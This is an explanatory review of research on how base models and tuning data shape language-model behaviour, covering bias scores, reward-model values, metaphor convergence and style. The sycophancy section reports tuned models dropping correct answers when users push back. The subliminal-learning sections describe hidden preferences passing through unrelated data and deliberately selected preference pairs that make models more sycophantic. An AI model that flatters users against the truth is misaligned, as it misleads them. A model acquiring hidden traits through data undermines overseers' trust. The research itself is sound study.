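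The base models were OLMo-7B, an early relative of Olmo 3, and Google's T5-11B. Their developers had tuned OLMo on Tülu 2, the predecessor of the Tülu 3 mixture, and T5 on FLAN. Itzhak and colleagues trained both base models on both datasets, after cutting FLAN from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tülu 2. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which determine random details of training such as the order of the examples.

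To see how the models group, they treated each model's scores as a list of numbers and measured the distances between lists. The silhouette score of a model is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other models in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the models in the other group. The score is 1 if all members of a group are identical, and near 0 if the grouping explains nothing. The table gives the average silhouette score for each way of grouping the models. The last row covers six models that other developers had made from Llama 2 and Mistral by tuning them on Tülu 2 or ShareGPT.

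| Models and scores compared | Grouped by base | Grouped by data | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo and T5, one score per bias | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| OLMo and T5, separate scores for each scenario | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.006 |
| Llama 2 and Mistral, separate scores for each scenario | 0.096 | 0.014 | −0.001 |

Grouping by base fits better in every row. A clustering program run without either label also sorted the OLMo and T5 models by base, with two exceptions. But all the scores are close to 0. In the first row, models with different bases were only about 12% farther apart than models with the same base.

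When the published bias scores are averaged over seeds, replacing the base model changes a score by 0.10 on average, and replacing the dataset changes it by 0.07. Random differences between training runs inflate both figures, so the base model's effect is probably somewhat larger relative to the dataset's than this ratio suggests. Even so, Itzhak and colleagues understate the effect of tuning data when they describe it as minor adjustments.

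Some biases follow the base model closely and others follow the data, as these average scores show.

| Bias | OLMo, Tülu 2 | OLMo, FLAN | T5, Tülu 2 | T5, FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Before tuning, neither base model showed it on valid arguments (scores of 0.04 and −0.03). Tuning produced the bias, and the base model determined its direction. Loss aversion, or weighing losses more heavily than equal gains, appears in both models tuned on Tülu 2 and in neither model tuned on FLAN. These are among the clearest cases, and a few of the 32 biases would fit such patterns by chance. Scores also vary considerably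 between seeds. OLMo tuned on Tülu 2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias in its three runs.

The comparison probably understates the effect of data, because the two datasets in each half of the study overlap. Tülu 2 includes examples from both FLAN and ShareGPT. Among the base models, OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text.

The Llama 2 and Mistral result agrees with the main result but can't confirm it statistically. Six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so one random split in ten matches the split by base model exactly. A test that requires the real grouping to beat 95% of random ones will therefore almost never give a significant result, however cleanly the models separate.

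### Values in reward models

A similar pattern appears in reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

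Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the pretrained Llama and Gemma models. The difference persisted when they trained new reward models on identical data. So two developers who share a preference dataset may still train their chat models towards somewhat different values if they build their reward models on different base models.

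*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model's family, whichever preference data they were trained on. The preference data also affects their ratings, as models trained on Tülu data rate Tülu's answers higher than models trained on another dataset, Skywork, do.

### Giving in to the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, for example by dropping a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from several model families on multiple-choice questions. They measured how firmly a model holds its own answer $a$ against a suggested answer $x$ as

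$$\text{gap} = \log p(a) - \log p(x)$$

The push of a suggestion is the amount by which it reduces the gap in log probability between the model's own answer and the suggested one. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested answer 10%, a gap of 2.08. If the suggestion changes these to 50% and 40%, the gap falls to 0.22. The push is 1.86, but the model keeps its answer. A model that starts at 45% and 35% has a gap of 0.25, so the same push would change its answer. A count of changed answers therefore doesn't separate the effect of the suggestion from the size of the initial gap.

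Claims from some sources already move base models more than claims from others, as measured by push. For example, a professor's claim has more push than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons on each of four datasets for each released model and its base. In 196 of 200 cases, the same source had more push in both models.

When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their correct answers, and every tuned checkpoint gave them up more often than its base did. The comparison leaves out the OLMo 2 base model, which stopped giving usable answers in the second turn. Meta, Alibaba and Mistral used their own tuning data, so a single public dataset can't explain why all their models became more compliant. The cause could be similar preferences among raters, similar training methods or text from the same few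 teacher models.

Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3 both start from Llama 3.1 8B, but Meta tuned the first on private data and the Allen Institute tuned the second on its public mixture. When the user named a wrong alternative, Llama 3.1 Instruct accepted it on nearly all the questions where it had been most confident in the correct answer. Tülu 3 accepted it on between a third and three quarters of such questions, depending on the training stage, and the base model on about half. The shared base therefore doesn't determine this behaviour. However, the two recipes differ in method as well as data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

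### Planting a metaphor

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested whether tuning data can give a model a new idea or only strengthen ideas it already favours. They tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 examples from LIMA, a small hand-picked instruction set, plus 30 metaphors that taught it the form "X is a Y". They later tested the model on time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. None of the 30 metaphors concerned these topics or used the images the researchers expected the model to use for them. The model still developed clear favourite images for most topics, such as a river for time and a shadow for doubt.

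They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data and sampled 100 new metaphors for each topic. The added metaphor appeared in 48% to 92% of the samples if it had already been the model's most common one for that topic, and in 1% to 12% if it had been the sixth most common. Deliberately implausible food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich, did not appear at all.

Those runs trained only a small add-on to the model. Fortier and colleagues repeated them, training all the parameters. The table shows the share of samples in the repeat that used the favoured image.

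| Topic | Favoured image | Nothing planted | Favoured image planted | Food image planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia | Photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt | Shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language | Map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope | Seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

Again, the model never used the planted food images, but planting them made the favourite less common for every topic, with a large drop for nostalgia. An unusual example might therefore make a model repeat its favourites less often even if the model never copies the example, though single training runs are weak evidence for this.

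The model did begin to describe time as a sandwich when Fortier and colleagues put five to seven copies of the metaphor in its training data. This is in tension with their conclusion that tuning data can amplify convergence but not introduce it. They reply that even one copy is a generous test, because models converge on the same answers to many prompts that never appear in their tuning data.

The model trained on the data for 14 epochs, so it saw an example with one copy 14 times and an example with five to seven copies 70 to 98 times. Five to seven copies also make up 0.5% to 0.7% of this small dataset. The same share of the Tülu 3 SFT mixture would be roughly 4,700 to 6,600 examples, though nobody knows whether the share or the number of repetitions matters more.

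A dataset's popularity alone doesn't supply that repetition. If 1,000 developers train on a dataset that contains one odd metaphor, each model still trains on only one example of it. Repetition within a single training mixture can come from the same example arriving by two routes, from reworded versions of it, or from a teacher model that often uses the same phrase. Stock refusals and claims that OpenAI built the model can easily appear that often. Heavily reused data is therefore a plausible source of such habits, but a less likely source of a single surprising answer to a particular prompt.

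The experiments cover only SFT, but preference training also added a good deal of convergence. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, the average similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.71 after SFT to 0.80 after DPO. The experiments also don't test images that are sensible but new to the model, which the model might adopt more easily than sushi or a sandwich.

### Favourite metaphors before tuning

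If the favourites come from pretraining, untuned models should have them too. An untuned model doesn't follow instructions, so Fortier and colleagues gave it the opening of a sentence to complete. The answers were fairly varied when the prompt was only "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", but each model settled on favourites when "Sure! Happy to help." was added in front, as a chatbot might begin.

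| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

This is good evidence that a model can be repetitive without any post-training, but weaker evidence that pretraining makes different models similar, because all three models have the same most common response for only two of the five topics.

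Untuned OLMo 3 usually called time a thief, but the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from its SFT, DPO and final versions all call it a river, the image that also dominated the tuned models in the *Artificial Hivemind* data. This is weak evidence, because they print only one answer per stage and the prompts differed. But if the change is real, tuning moved OLMo 3 from one familiar image to another and made it more like other models. A shared dataset could do this without introducing a new image. Each base model can already produce several, and the dataset could strengthen the same one in all of them.

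Small changes in context can affect which image a model uses most. When the prompt for untuned Llama began with three common metaphors, 82% of its metaphors for time used a river, compared with 27% when the prompt began with three less conventional ones. Tuning Llama on LIMA also changed its most common image for language from a bridge to a map, and for nostalgia from a time machine to a photograph.

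These results also suggest that one shared example may affect base models differently. The planted image of time as a thief, which had ranked sixth, had little effect on Llama. In OLMo 3 or Qwen3, which already favour that image, the same example might have dominated. Planting it in all three models would make the study a properly crossed experiment.

Base models also don't show what a model would write without any influence from chatbots, because their pretraining text from the web includes chatbot output. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may converge so readily because its pretraining data included more instruction-style text. An older chatbot's habits could reach a new base model through pretraining data, even if the new model's developer avoided every shared tuning set.

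### Hidden traits in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a teacher's preference from unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They delete any output that contains more than numbers, then tune a student model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

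Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different bases. Their explanation was that a student with the same starting parameters as its teacher moves in a similar direction when it learns from the teacher's outputs. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested which parts of the base have to match. They used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher that had no preference. In the table, a run counts as a clear transfer if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student.

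| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 |
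| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect doesn't require a shared base, but it is much weaker without one. The advantage of a shared base disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full list of word probabilities instead of its text. Public tuning datasets usually contain only text, so the results in the table are more relevant to them.

In other studies, transfer through text also occurs mostly between models that share a base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters answered the public Alpaca instructions. Training on these unrelated answers made a student with the same base better at counting letters. A student based on NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control,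 although it could learn the skill from direct training.

Selected preference data can shift different base models in the same direction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes selecting 25,000 pairs from about 740,000 in the public Tülu 2.5 preference data. A small OLMo model scored each pair by how much an instruction to be sycophantic raised its preference for the chosen response over the rejected one. Every student model tested, including those from other families, became more sycophantic after DPO on the selected pairs than after DPO on random pairs. Because the pairs were selected deliberately, this doesn't show that the full dataset has the same effect. But a developer who filters public pairs with one model's scores could accidentally spread a trait to several base models.

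These findings mean that the effect of a shared dataset can depend on the base model. Responses written by a Qwen model, for example, might pass more of that model's hidden preferences to students based on the same Qwen model than to others. In experiments that test only whether models group by base or by dataset, much of the resulting similarity would appear to be an effect of the base.

### Style

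The evidence on style is less complete. Feuer and Hegde showed that students copy their teachers' formatting, but they did not complete the crossed design by comparing the formatting of students that had different base models and the same teacher.

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) tuned 12 base models on ten datasets, including Alpaca, UltraChat and LIMA, and trained 1,070 models in all. They then mapped 757 of these models by the probabilities each assigned to text. Models from the same base family lay close together, whichever dataset they were tuned on.

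This finding is compatible with the formatting result because the two measure different things. A model's probabilities for a body of text reflect everything it has learned about language, nearly all of it in pretraining. A complete change in its use of bold type and bullet points would be obvious to a reader but might not move the model far on such a map. Tuning data can therefore set the visible style of an answer while the base model still determines most of the underlying probabilities. No one has yet measured how much more alike two different base models sound after learning from the same teacher.

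### Small models and low-rank tuning

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model and trains a small add-on. For a table of parameters $W_0$, the tuned version is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow tables, the rank $r$ sets how narrow they are, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the change. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 64 means training about 0.5 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. A method that changes so little could make the base model look more important than it would be after full training.

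Low-rank tuning (LoRA) alone probably doesn't explain why the base model matters so much. Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA for their OLMo and T5 models. The average bias scores of these models correlated with those of the fully tuned originals at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, so they are only rough stand-ins. But the Llama 2 and Mistral models had full tuning and also grouped by base model. Harada and colleagues found that LoRA and full tuning took models along almost the same path on their map, and the metaphor results were similar with both methods.

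For subliminal learning, LoRA may instead exaggerate how much passes through data. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time when the system prompt matched the one from training, but only 12.9% without a system prompt. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The models and training settings differ, so both results may be correct, but neither suggests that hidden preferences pass reliably through ordinary tuning data.

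Most of the models tested have 11 billion parameters or fewer, but the base model's influence did not weaken in the larger ones. The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally widened with model size in the Llama and Gemma families, and Yao and colleagues found that suggestions affected models of up to 72 billion parameters in much the same way as smaller ones.

The amount of tuning data is a more serious limit. Fortier and colleagues used about 1,000 examples, Harada and colleagues 1,000 or 20,000, and Itzhak and colleagues about 350,000. By comparison, the SFT data for Olmo 3's Think line has about 2.27 million. Going from 1,000 to 20,000 examples moved models only slightly on the map. But a single metaphor that had no effect had a clear one after a few more copies were added, so data's influence on particular ideas may grow much faster than its influence on a model as a whole.
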